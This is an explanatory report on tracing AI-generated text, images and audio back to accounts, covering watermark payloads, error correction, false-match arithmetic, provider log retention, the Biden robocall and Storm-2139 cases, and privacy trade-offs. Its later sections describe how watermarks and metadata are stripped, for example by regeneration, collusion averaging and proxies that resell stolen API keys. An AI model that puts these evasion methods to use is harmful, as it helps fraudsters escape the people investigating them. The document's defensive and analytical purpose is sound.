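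Small error rates add up when there are many keys. With a 1% false-match rate per key, an unmarked text has about a one in ten chance of matching at least one of ten keys. The stricter threshold of z = 4 falsely matches about one unmarked text in 30,000 per key, but with a million keys it would still produce about 33 false matches for a single text. To keep the risk across the whole search at one in 30,000, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 6.5, which the appeal would only just reach. An appeal half as long, with the same share of green tokens, would have a z of 4.6. That would be good evidence of a watermark if everyone shared one key, but not enough to identify one key among a million.

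*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proved that watermarks which slightly bias every token always have such a gap. At some text lengths, a detector can determine with near certainty that a model wrote the text, but every method of identifying the user almost certainly fails. The length needed to identify a user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so going from a thousand users to a million roughly doubles it.

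Giving each user a separate key can also make detection slow. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* rejects this approach because the detector would have to try every key, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. A provider with a few thousand business customers could probably manage, since checking each key only requires recomputing the lists for a few hundred tokens.

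### One key with a payload

If a watermark carries a payload, the detector can read the identifier from the text instead of testing every candidate. Sixteen bits are enough for 65,536 identifiers, 20 bits for about a million and 30 bits for about a billion. A provider could therefore number its customers' apps with a much shorter payload than it would need to number every user of those apps.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* shows how to embed an identifier using ordinary watermark keys. For a 20-bit identifier, the provider creates 20 pairs of keys, with one key in each pair standing for 0 and the other for 1. If the third bit of the app's identifier is 1, the software marks some passages with the "1" key from the third pair. The detector has to test only 40 keys, instead of the roughly one million it would have to test if each identifier had its own key.

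Most recent methods assign payload bits to individual tokens. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, explain the common procedure, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. The software combines the key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to choose one position in the payload.
2. It splits the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1.
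3. It looks up the payload's bit at that position and raises the scores of all tokens in the matching half.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

The detector repeats the first two steps and checks which half each token belongs to. Each token counts as a vote for 0 or 1 for the bit it carries, and the majority decides each bit. In the appeal, for example, the word after "badly" might carry the seventh bit. If that word, "damaged", is in the half for 1, it counts as a vote that the seventh bit is 1.

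A 200-token text provides about 12 votes per bit for a 16-bit payload, but only about six for a 32-bit one. These are averages, because the software chooses the positions pseudorandomly. According to a formula in *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), there is up to a 6% chance that at least one of the 32 bits gets no votes.

Some older methods avoid this problem by mixing the whole payload into the random number generator's seed, so that every token is evidence about every bit. But then the detector has to try every possible payload. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that have to go through the text 2^b times for a payload of b bits. With 32 bits, one of these methods reportedly took about eight hours to decode one short text, and a faster one took 2.3 hours.

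SynthID-Text only shows whether a watermark is present. Wang and colleagues extended its tournament to carry a payload. If the payload bit is 0, they compare candidate tokens by their usual secret bits, and if it is 1, they flip those bits first, so the candidates that would have won tend to lose. This suggests that Google and Anthropic could add a payload while keeping the tournament, but it isn't evidence that they have.

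### Correcting errors in the payload

One wrong bit can turn the writing app's number into another customer's. An error-correcting code reduces this risk by adding extra bits. A crude code repeats every bit three times, and the decoder takes the majority. Better codes turn each payload into a longer string, called a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many places. If a few bits are wrong, the right codeword is still the closest one.

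*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) turns a 24-bit payload into a 127-bit codeword, with one bit per token. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the decoder finds the right one if at most 17 bits are wrong. It compares the extracted bits with a table of all 16.8 million codewords, which takes up 256 MB. A table for 32-bit payloads would need 64 GB.

This method recovered payloads of 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens. At 127 tokens it still worked well for base models, but less well for some instruction-tuned models, the kind chatbots use. The method interferes heavily with word choice. The software adds 6 to the scores of the favoured half and always picks the highest-scoring token, so a token from the other half appears only if the model gives it at least about 400 times the probability of the most likely token in the favoured half.

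*WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Its code doubles the length of the payload, so 32 bits become 64. To collect enough votes for all 64, the software adjusts the probabilities for each token ten times in a row, splitting the vocabulary differently each time, and spreads these adjustments, called layers, over several bits. In one test, votes from the first layer were right 72% of the time and votes from the tenth only 57%. The software therefore shuffles the layers so that no bit always gets the least accurate ones.

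WeaveMark's decoder also takes into account the size of each majority. A vote of 100 to 99 and a vote of 100 to 0 both favour the same value, but the decoder is much more likely to overrule the narrow one when it searches for the closest codeword.

### Accuracy in bits and in whole messages

Researchers measure accuracy in two ways. Bit accuracy is the share of bits that the detector reads correctly. Random guessing would score about 50%. The match rate is the share of texts from which the detector recovers the entire payload. The match rate matters more for tracing, because an identifier with a wrong bit leads to the wrong account or to none.

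A method can have higher bit accuracy and still recover fewer whole messages. Park and colleagues compared WeaveMark with an earlier method, BiMark, on unedited 200-token texts generated with the open model LLaMA-3-8B and carrying 32-bit payloads. BiMark had the higher bit accuracy, 93.2% against 90.5%. But WeaveMark recovered the whole message from 89.8% of the texts and BiMark from only 20.8%, mainly because WeaveMark's code could correct bit errors.

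Zhu and colleagues used HiMark to embed 32 bits in each 300-token text, then had a paraphrasing model rewrite the texts lightly. HiMark's headline figure of 90.01% is the share of bits recovered correctly after that rewriting. BiMark recovered 52.4% in the same test, little better than guessing, so HiMark clearly withstands light paraphrasing better. However, if each bit is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all 32 bits will be right in only about 3% of texts.

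The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to be concentrated in some texts. On the same assumption, BiMark's 93.2% would mean recovering about 10% of messages whole, and Park and colleagues measured twice that. Even so, HiMark would be unlikely to recover whole messages close to 90% of the time unless Zhu and colleagues added an error-correcting code.

*StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a payload that contains a user ID, a time and a model ID. It reports a bit accuracy of 92% for 24 bits in 300 tokens. A 24-bit payload would not hold much of this information, since the time of day to the nearest second alone takes 17 bits.

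| Method | Payload and length | Editing | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveMark | 32 bits, 200 tokens | None | Whole messages | 89.8% |
| BiMark | 32 bits, 200 tokens | None | Whole messages | 20.8% |
| WeaveMark | 32 bits, 200 tokens | 10% of tokens replaced by synonyms | Whole messages | 32.1% |
| WeaveMark | 16 bits, 200 tokens | 10% of tokens replaced by synonyms | Whole messages | 86.0% |
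| WeaveMark | 64 bits, 500 tokens | None | Whole messages | 89.3% |
| HiMark | 32 bits, 300 tokens | Light paraphrase | Bits | 90.0% |
| StealthInk | 24 bits, 300 tokens | None | Bits | 92% |

The synonym results are a good reason to assign numbers to apps instead of users. A 16-bit payload has enough numbers for more apps than most providers' customers run, and it survives this much editing far better than a 32-bit payload.

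Figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. Janas and colleagues cite a 94% match rate for 32-bit payloads with a method that Park and colleagues call RSBH. When Park and colleagues tested RSBH on 200-token texts, it recovered 17.1% of payloads. They had set its bias to 2. A stronger bias would have recovered more payloads but reduced the quality of the text somewhat, and the bias setting may not explain the whole difference.

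In theory, much shorter texts could be enough. For watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, Li and colleagues proved that the minimum length is roughly the number of bits in the identifier divided by the entropy per token. If each token has two bits of entropy, that is about 10 tokens for a million users, or 15 if the chance of naming any innocent user must stay below one in a thousand. But their decoder needs the unedited text and the model's own probabilities.

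Computer code has much less entropy. *DERMARK* (2025) reports that payloads often fail to embed in low-entropy text, so it proposes using more text to carry each bit when the words are predictable.

Pictures have more room than text for an identifier. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 simulated users a 64-bit string and attributed each picture to the user whose string was closest to the one extracted from it. With one of the watermarks tested, they identified the right user for 99.8% of unedited pictures on average, although the pictures measured only 128 by 128 pixels.

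### False matches in unmarked content

A payload decoder returns bits for any file, including an ordinary photograph of a real bakery. Suppose these bits are as random as coin tosses and every account has a 32-bit identifier. If the provider accepts up to four wrong bits, the number of strings that match a particular account is

1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449

The terms count the strings with zero, one, two, three and four wrong bits. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings, so the photograph matches that account with a probability of about 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in 100,000. A provider that compares the photograph with a million accounts would therefore get about ten false matches.

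In general, for n bits, e permitted errors and N accounts, the expected number of false matches is

N × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,e)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i wrong bits out of n.

| Bits | Errors allowed | Chance for one account | False matches, 1 million accounts | False matches, 1 billion accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 4 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 9,700 |
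| 64 | 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 0.28 |

Tolerating four errors in a 32-bit payload makes a false match about 40,000 times as likely as requiring a perfect match. A provider that required a perfect match would have few false matches, but it would miss every payload with even one damaged bit. With 64 bits, it can tolerate eight errors at almost the same risk of a false match as a perfect 32-bit match. Among a billion accounts, an unmarked photograph would still have 0.28 expected matches, so about one such photograph in four would match at least one account.

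Jiang and colleagues found that their decoder returned a 1 more often than a 0 at some positions in ordinary photographs. When they calculated the risk of false matches for 100 million users, they therefore assumed that each bit of an unmarked picture matches a given user's with a probability of 55% rather than 50%. At their threshold, which allows up to six wrong bits out of 64, this raises the expected number of false matches from about 0.0005 to 0.06. Their assumption is cautious, and their experiments produced fewer false matches than the same kind of calculation predicted.

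### Why a presence test must come first

A decoder that looks for the closest identifier will always return one, even if the content has no watermark. The provider should therefore check for a watermark before trying to read a payload.

Many methods use the score of the best-matching identifier to decide both whether text is watermarked and which identifier it carries. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that with this approach, more human writing appears to have a watermark as a provider gains users, because the best of a million random scores will be high even for text that a person wrote. The provider can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more watermarked text.

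Fu and Russell propose reserving some tokens for a presence mark that is the same for every user. A hash of the preceding tokens selects these tokens, so the detector can find them without knowing the user. WeaveMark similarly sets aside some of its layers for the same purpose. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its presence test requires a z-score of about 2.3 whether the payload has 16 or 32 bits. BiMark, which takes the shortcut, requires 4.5 for 16 bits and 5.6 for 32.

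Any capacity reserved for the presence mark can't carry the payload. When Park and colleagues set aside two of WeaveMark's ten layers for the presence mark, the match rate for 32-bit messages fell from 89.8% to 71.2%. The lower figure is more realistic for a provider that wants to trace text safely.

If the presence test passes only one unmarked item in 30,000 and its errors are independent of the payload's, the average number of false matches per unmarked photograph falls from ten to about 0.0003. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its theory by treating "no watermark" as one of the possible messages and limiting the false alarm rate in advance. It also describes existing multi-bit methods as less mature than those that only detect a watermark.

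A presence test doesn't prevent misattribution when the content is marked but the payload is damaged. Heavy editing of the appeal may leave its watermark detectable but change the bits so that they point to another customer. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each new user a string that differs as much as possible from all existing ones. Among their 100,000 users, even the most similar strings differed in about 14 of the 64 bits, so a picture within six bits of one user's string couldn't also be within six bits of another's.

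### Users who pool their outputs

Suppose the fraudster takes one paragraph of the appeal from each of three writing apps. The apps' numbers differ in many positions, and the votes conflict in those positions. The majority votes might then produce the number of a fourth app that the fraudster never used for the appeal.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* deals with this with fingerprinting codes, which are designed to catch people who combine their copies of a work. In the usual example, a film distributor sends an advance copy to each reviewer and hides one letter of that reviewer's codeword in each of several scenes. Reviewers who want to leak the film can mix scenes from their copies, but they can't create a version of a scene that none of them received. The distributor chooses the codewords so that any such mixture points to at least one of the culprits and, almost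 certainly, to nobody else. The distributor can't be sure of catching them all, since they could leak one copy unchanged.

These codes are long. According to the paper, one of the best has a length of 100c² ln(n)λ bits, where c is the largest number of colluders, n is the number of users and λ is a security parameter that makes failure less likely as it grows. For two colluders among a million users, that is about 5,500 bits before multiplying by λ. WeaveMark needed 500 tokens for 64 bits, so at the same rate 5,500 bits would take more than 40,000 tokens. More efficient codes exist, but an ordinary email is probably still far too short to carry one.

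The proof also assumes that nobody without the key can notice the watermark, which isn't true of the green-list method. Colluders who could tell which passages carried which bits could keep only the passages that revealed very little. The guarantee would then hold only if they published almost everything the model had written for them.

Pooling does much less to hide the provider. One sufficiently long passage from any account is enough for the presence test. Clear evidence of both a 0 and a 1 at the same position also suggests that more than one account was involved. Combining many answers from the same account gains nothing, because they all have the same identifier.

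Colluders can average several differently marked copies of the same picture. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) explains that averaging pushes the extracted bits towards an ambiguous value between 0 and 1, and that each of K users' marks keeps only 1/K of its strength. The paper proposes giving each user a direction in a high-dimensional space instead of a string of bits, and its method could identify every member of groups of up to 20. Customers who license an image may well have the differently marked copies that the attack requires. An image generator normally produces a new picture for every request, so the bakery fraudster would have had less opportunity to use this attack.

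Customers with separately marked copies of a model can combine those copies into one model. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the marks may hold too few bits for a code that traces colluders. Such codes also work only after customers have combined their copies, so the paper seeks a way to prevent collusion.

### What providers are known to embed

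There is no public evidence that any major provider puts an account number in its watermarks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both deny that theirs identify users. Google's public detector doesn't report an account either, although this doesn't show what the company's internal tools can read.

The closest known case is the GUID in images from Microsoft's Paint and Photos, which identifies an image, not an account. Jiang and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that the image watermarks of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were the same for all users. Li's findings show that this is no longer true of every Microsoft product.

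Besides accuracy, privacy is a reason for providers to avoid embedding account numbers. Fu and Russell point out that people sometimes ask a model to rephrase a text to hide their writing style, and a payload could let the provider trace the new version back to them. But they also argue that a payload could be less intrusive than monitoring every customer's requests, because the provider could wait until spam appeared and then identify only the account that produced it.

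Outsiders could look for hidden account-level keys by adapting Desyatirikov's test. They would send identical prompts to the same model from two accounts. If the model consistently used some words more often for one account than for the other, the watermark might depend on the account. Different settings or model versions could have the same effect, so the tester would have to rule those out first.

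## The records a tag must point to

The GUID that Paint writes into a picture can lead to an account only if Microsoft keeps a table that pairs the two. If the company deletes the table, the GUID is still in the picture and still unique, but nobody can match it to an account. API keys and watermark payloads also depend on such tables. The largest AI companies often delete these records within a month, though a tag may survive in a file for decades.

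### What providers keep and for how long

OpenAI logs API requests to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as a safety classifier's results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic has the same standard period for API customers, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Microsoft also stores prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for up to 30 days, under an ID for the customer's resource, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over stolen access to that service.

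A thirty-day log can expire before anyone reports a fraud. Suppose the fraudster generated the bakery picture on 1 September and collected money throughout the month, and a donor complained on 10 October. The default log would have expired by then. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep material for longer if the law requires it or if they need it to deal with misuse. But a request for a picture of a burnt-out bakery looks innocent, so a classifier would be unlikely to flag it. The exceptions mainly preserve content that looks harmful when the model generates it.

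The retention period also depends on which features an app uses. OpenAI keeps some stored conversations until the developer deletes them, but it keeps no abuse log for audio transcription. For speech generation, which matters more in the case of a fake phone call, it keeps abuse logs for the usual 30 days.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and offers the arrangement for image generation as well as text. If the greeting-card developer had such a contract, OpenAI would still have the developer's account details, bills and usage statistics, but no stored prompts to search. The main exception is that OpenAI keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for manual review under every arrangement. Under such contracts, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety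 classifiers, so its records might show that a request triggered a warning but not what the customer asked.

Both companies revised these terms in 2026. In June, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models and made zero retention unavailable for them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses objected because the policy made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic then announced an alternative in which customers store the monitored data in their own cloud and, according to The Stack, under their own retention policies. "Drops" in the title is a little strong, because Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default and is phasing in the alternative from autumn 2026.

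A customer can also buy access to a model through a cloud company, which may keep its own records. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers some models only to customers who let it retain their data and share it with the model's provider. Its documentation gives Claude Fable 5 as an example. An investigator might therefore find the same prompt at both companies.

### Users behind an application

All users of the greeting-card app share the developer's API key, so the provider can't tell from the key which of them sent a request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a "safety identifier", a string that is different for each user. It advises them to create the string by hashing a username or email address, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information.

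If a developer sends OpenAI a hash of the user's email address with each request, OpenAI can see which requests came from the same user and block that user without knowing who it is. To find the name, an investigator needs the developer's list of users. The developer hashes each address on the list and looks for the hash that matches.

The hash gives less protection against someone who already has a suspect. If the app uses an ordinary hash function without a secret key, anyone who can see the identifier can hash the suspect's email address and check whether the result matches. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, so that an outsider would need the key to test a guess.

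Some apps reach a model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many AI companies. When an AI company requires a user identity, OpenRouter combines the app's identifier with other information into a new hash and never forwards the original. If the app sends no identifier, all its users look like one user to the AI company. The investigator would have to go from the AI company to OpenRouter, then to the developer, then to the user, and each company may delete its records on a different date.

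Outsiders can't search these records themselves. Sometimes a company investigates after a complaint, or two companies compare findings, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did in 2026. Regulators and police can use subpoenas. In the United States, a private victim can sue unidentified people as "John Does" and use discovery, the court process for demanding documents from others. Subpoenas played a large part in the best-documented case of a traced AI recording, and Microsoft used a John Doe lawsuit against a group that had stolen access to its models.

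### The robocall imitating President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, counts 9,581 calls. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom, the first company to carry some of these calls, nevertheless gave them the highest level of caller-ID attestation, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

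*Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes how the security company Pindrop analysed the voice in the 39-second recording. Pindrop removed silence and noise, divided the recording into 155 segments and compared its characteristics with those of 122 speech generators. It found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. The analysis did not depend on a watermark, and it did not identify an account.

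ElevenLabs offered a public classifier for its own audio. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*, report that it gave the telephone recording of the call a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs, but gave Pindrop's cleaned version of the same speech 84%. A journalist who had tested only the telephone recording would probably have looked for another company.

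Within a week of the calls, ElevenLabs had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to an unnamed person quoted by Murphy and colleagues. The company would not comment, so the method is not public. ElevenLabs could have searched its records for the script, which included the unusual phrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Customers had to pay by credit card to clone a voice, so the company probably had a payment record too, but it isn't clear whether the authorities received it.

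The account belonged to Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans. He told NBC News that he made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and did not know how Kramer would use it (*A magician says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024). He showed reporters that ElevenLabs had closed his account, which was linked to his main email address. The closure notice mentioned only "unusual activity", but he also had what appeared to be the original audio, which was longer and clearer than the recording of the call. His text messages, call logs and payment records connected him to Kramer.

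Investigators had already found Kramer through call records and a subpoena. When one telephone company passes a call to the next, each has a record of where the call came from. An industry group that traces illegal calls worked back to Lingo, which identified Life Corp. as the company that had sent it the calls. In its response to a subpoena, dated 7 February, Life Corp. named Kramer as the client of an affiliated calling business. NBC published Carpenter's story more than two weeks later.

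The FCC then obtained Kramer's emails, including the script he sent to the magician and the audio he received in return. Carpenter had deleted his side of the correspondence at Kramer's request, but Kramer's response to a subpoena included these messages. The FCC cites Pindrop and NBC News as evidence that ElevenLabs was used, not any record from the company.

The case against Kramer rested on telephone records, emails and his own admissions. ElevenLabs' records seem to have led to the account of Carpenter, who made the audio, but investigators would still have needed his messages to connect him to Kramer. They could have traced the calls to Kramer in the same way if Carpenter had made the audio with a free program on his own computer.

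The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025, although he had admitted being behind the calls, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In November a federal judge ordered him to pay three voters $22,500 after he failed to appear in a civil case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either sum.

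### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities. The keys came from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the activity to a group the company calls Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed credentials from public sources and resold access.

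According to the Microsoft complaint, a buyer typed an image prompt into a program called de3u, which sent it to a server run by the group. This server, a reverse proxy, added a stolen key and forwarded the request to Azure. When Azure returned the image, the proxy saved a copy, logged the prompt and sent the image to the buyer.

Azure's records could identify the company whose stolen key was used to generate a picture, but that company was a victim. The record most likely to connect a picture with the buyer was on the group's own server. The images had Content Credentials naming the Azure OpenAI Service, but de3u could remove these credentials and replace them with its own metadata. Even if left in place, they would have identified only Microsoft's service.

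In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. A court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on, and the court filings became public in January. Members then speculated online about who the defendants were, and one post linked the alias "Fiz" to a LinkedIn profile. Microsoft's lawyers received emails blaming other members, and one email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. By the end of February, Microsoft had named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

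Microsoft says it identified the people it named through "investigation and discovery" but doesn't explain which evidence identified each person. The online posts and emails may have helped, but people trying to shift the blame are unreliable witnesses, so Microsoft presumably checked what they wrote. The security news site CyberScoop reported that Microsoft had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal cases.

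All four named defendants were accused of developing or running the tools. Four of the people accused of generating the harmful images appear in the complaint only under aliases, such as "dazz" and "jorge". A tag on a picture would have been most useful for finding these buyers, whom Microsoft had still not publicly identified after seven months. The investigation did disrupt the service, which may have mattered more to Microsoft than finding every customer.

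### Resold access and models without a provider

Attackers have continued to use resold access. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. They may have chosen these mainly to save money, but both also make the attackers harder to trace through an AI account.

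A reseller could also operate without stealing keys, by opening ordinary accounts under false names and letting hundreds of customers share them. The provider's log would correctly record the account, the prompt and the time, but the name on the account would be invented and the internet address would belong to the reseller's proxy. Police could try to follow the reseller's payments or seize its server, but they would learn who had sent a particular prompt only if the reseller had kept that information. Customers have good reason to prefer a reseller that doesn't keep it.

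An openly released model can run without a provider, so there may be no account or prompt log. Downloading the model from a public site may leave a record there, but the site may have similar records for everyone else who downloaded it, and copies can circulate elsewhere. Large models need expensive hardware, which many people rent. The rental company would have billing details and perhaps connection records, but it doesn't normally keep a copy of what a customer's model generates.

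In 2024, Pindrop traced a deepfake of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice to TorToise, an open-source speech generator. Pindrop also found three websites that offered imitations of her voice and reported that one, 101soundboard, seemed to use TorToise. The recording could have come from that website, another vendor's, or someone running TorToise at home. Analysis of the sound could not show which, because all of them could be using the same software. If the recording came from a website, there might be an account to find.

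### For and against tracing accounts

The robocall is a good argument for account-level tracing. Carpenter made the recording in less than 20 minutes, using an account linked to his everyday email address. People who don't expect trouble often don't hide, and some of them make fake intimate pictures or threatening messages that are worth tracing. A victim who can learn only that a picture came from a large AI company has little hope of stopping the person who made it.

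Tracing individual users can also protect an app's other users. If a provider can't tell the app's users apart, it may have to suspend the whole app to stop one of them. OpenRouter warns developers that if they don't send user identifiers, one user's misconduct can affect their entire account.

The strongest arguments against tracing concern people with a good reason to be anonymous. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to turn notes about falsified safety checks into an anonymous letter to a regulator, and the hospital obtains a copy. An embedded account number that anyone could read would expose the nurse, just as the Word GUID could expose the employee in Simon's example. If only the provider could read it, the hospital might still sue a "John Doe" and ask a court to order the provider to identify the nurse. American courts often require some evidence of wrongdoing before they unmask an anonymous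 speaker, but the nurse can't know the outcome when writing the letter.

A dissident has less protection, because the government demanding the name may also write the rules for obtaining it. It could order a provider to identify every account that had produced a particular leaflet. Deleting records after 30 days, which frustrated the donor in the bakery case, would protect a dissident who made a leaflet last year, because the provider would have no records to hand over.

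Tables can also leak. If every copy of a leaflet contained an account number, one leaked table could expose who wrote everything published in the period it covered. The company could replace a stolen key in a few minutes, but it couldn't withdraw leaflets that people had already copied. The damage would grow with each year of records kept.

Account-level tags are also likely to work worst against the people who cause the most harm. The nurse would probably use a personal account, while Storm-2139's customers used other people's keys. Tracing can still be useful, since Carpenter's case was probably closer to ordinary misuse than Storm-2139's was. But this limitation is a reason to keep account numbers out of tags that outsiders can read, and to have providers delete their own records quickly and make them difficult to search without a specific complaint.

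### Encrypted and pseudonymous identifiers

The simplest way to link outputs to accounts is to give each output a new random number and record the matching account in a private table. The provider can then make old outputs untraceable by deleting their rows, but it has to store a row for every output.

A provider could avoid the table by putting an encrypted account number in the watermark. For example, it could combine a 32-bit account number with 32 random bits and encrypt them as a single 64-bit payload. The random bits would make the payload different each time the same account was encoded. In tests by Park and colleagues, WeaveMark recovered payloads of this size from 89.3% of unedited 500-token texts, so the idea is feasible for a long letter but not for a short message.

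Encryption also helps reveal damage to the payload. If a single bit is wrong, a well-designed cipher decrypts the payload to an essentially random number rather than a neighbouring customer's. With a million accounts, that number would match one of them only about once in 4,300 times.

The provider can't delete an encrypted account number from copies already in circulation, and anyone who stole the key could read all of them. The provider could use a new key each month and destroy the old ones after a fixed period, which would have much the same effect as deleting rows from a table. It could also divide each key between itself and an independent body, so that neither could identify an author alone.

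Anthropic records every time a reviewer looks at retained customer data, in a log that reviewers can't alter. This discourages employees from browsing the data, but it doesn't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. One arrangement OpenAI describes keeps encrypted logs on the company's own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which further limits the company's access to prompts and responses. Customers store this content themselves, though OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests. If they find any, OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer sees the full alert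 and can choose to share the content.

This could work well after a theft like Storm-2139's, because a company whose key had been stolen would want to help. Its records might lead only as far as the thieves' proxy, though. It would work badly if the customer were the culprit, because a developer who had carried out the bakery fraud could refuse to share the prompts. OpenAI might not have an alert either, since asking for a picture of a burnt-out bakery isn't suspicious.

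## How tags are stripped or lost

Even a provider with complete records can't trace a picture that has lost its tag. Pictures often lose their tags by accident, for example when a social platform compresses them or somebody takes a screenshot. Signed metadata often disappears this way, but a good watermark usually survives. A watermark is much more likely to be lost when someone tries to remove it, though the attempt may damage the content.

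### Metadata on social platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post generated a clip with Sora, which was then OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. The newspaper then posted the clip on eight social platforms with their default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, in a description they had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several large platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard.

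One clip is a small sample, but the result was the same on every platform. An investigator who downloads the bakery picture from social media probably won't find a manifest in it. But a platform can read the metadata before discarding it and may still have the original upload, so it is worth asking for that file.

Newer tests have measured how often platforms label AI content rather than whether they keep its metadata. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

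Labels go missing partly because companies store the same information in different places. According to IPTC, Google and OpenAI put it inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn apparently reads only the manifest, and Instagram only the photo metadata. Pinterest reads both, but couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. A post without a label may therefore have started as a properly tagged file.

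YouTube now also labels videos automatically when it detects AI. Creators can change a label they think is wrong, but not if the file's metadata shows that the video is fully AI-generated, according to The Washington Times (2026). This rule makes the metadata more useful to viewers, but gives dishonest uploaders a reason to remove it before uploading.

A screenshot loses the original metadata because the phone makes a new file from the pixels on its screen. The new file may have its own metadata, which describes the phone. If the donor in the bakery case sends the investigator a screenshot, any device named in its metadata is probably the donor's.

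Converting a file to another format can also remove the manifest, or leave one whose hard binding no longer matches.

Some of this loss is reversible, because a watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends combining watermarks with stored manifests in this way. It also recommends that social platforms let users download the full manifest. Either measure would help with accidental loss, but a fraudster could still remove the metadata before uploading the picture and try to remove the watermark too.

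### Image watermarks under ordinary and deliberate changes

People can have honest reasons for removing a tag. Microsoft itself gave customers a program that removed the GUID from their Word documents. But the watermark removal methods researchers have developed would work as well for a fraudster as for someone protecting their privacy.

*SPFM-Net* (2026) compares ordinary edits with deliberate attacks on Stable Signature, a Meta watermark built into the image generator. The table gives the share of payload bits that the detector misread and how many bits would be wrong in a 64-bit payload at the same error rate. Random guessing would get 32 of the 64 bits wrong on average.

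| Change to the picture | Wrong bits | Equivalent in a 64-bit payload |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 0% | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 6% | 4 |
| Added noise | 6% | 4 |
| Blurring | 8% | 5 |
| Regeneration by another model (two methods) | 44–46% | 28–29 |
| Specialised removal (two methods) | 48% | 31 |

A provider that tolerates eight wrong bits out of 64 could still identify the account after any of the ordinary edits. After regeneration, the payload would contain almost no information.

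Regeneration works because an image watermark has to be invisible, so the picture would look much the same without it. A generative model reduces the picture to a compact description of what it shows, then draws it again from that description. The new version still shows a burnt-out bakery, but the fine detail has new values. The watermark was in the old values, and nothing in the description leads the model to reproduce them.

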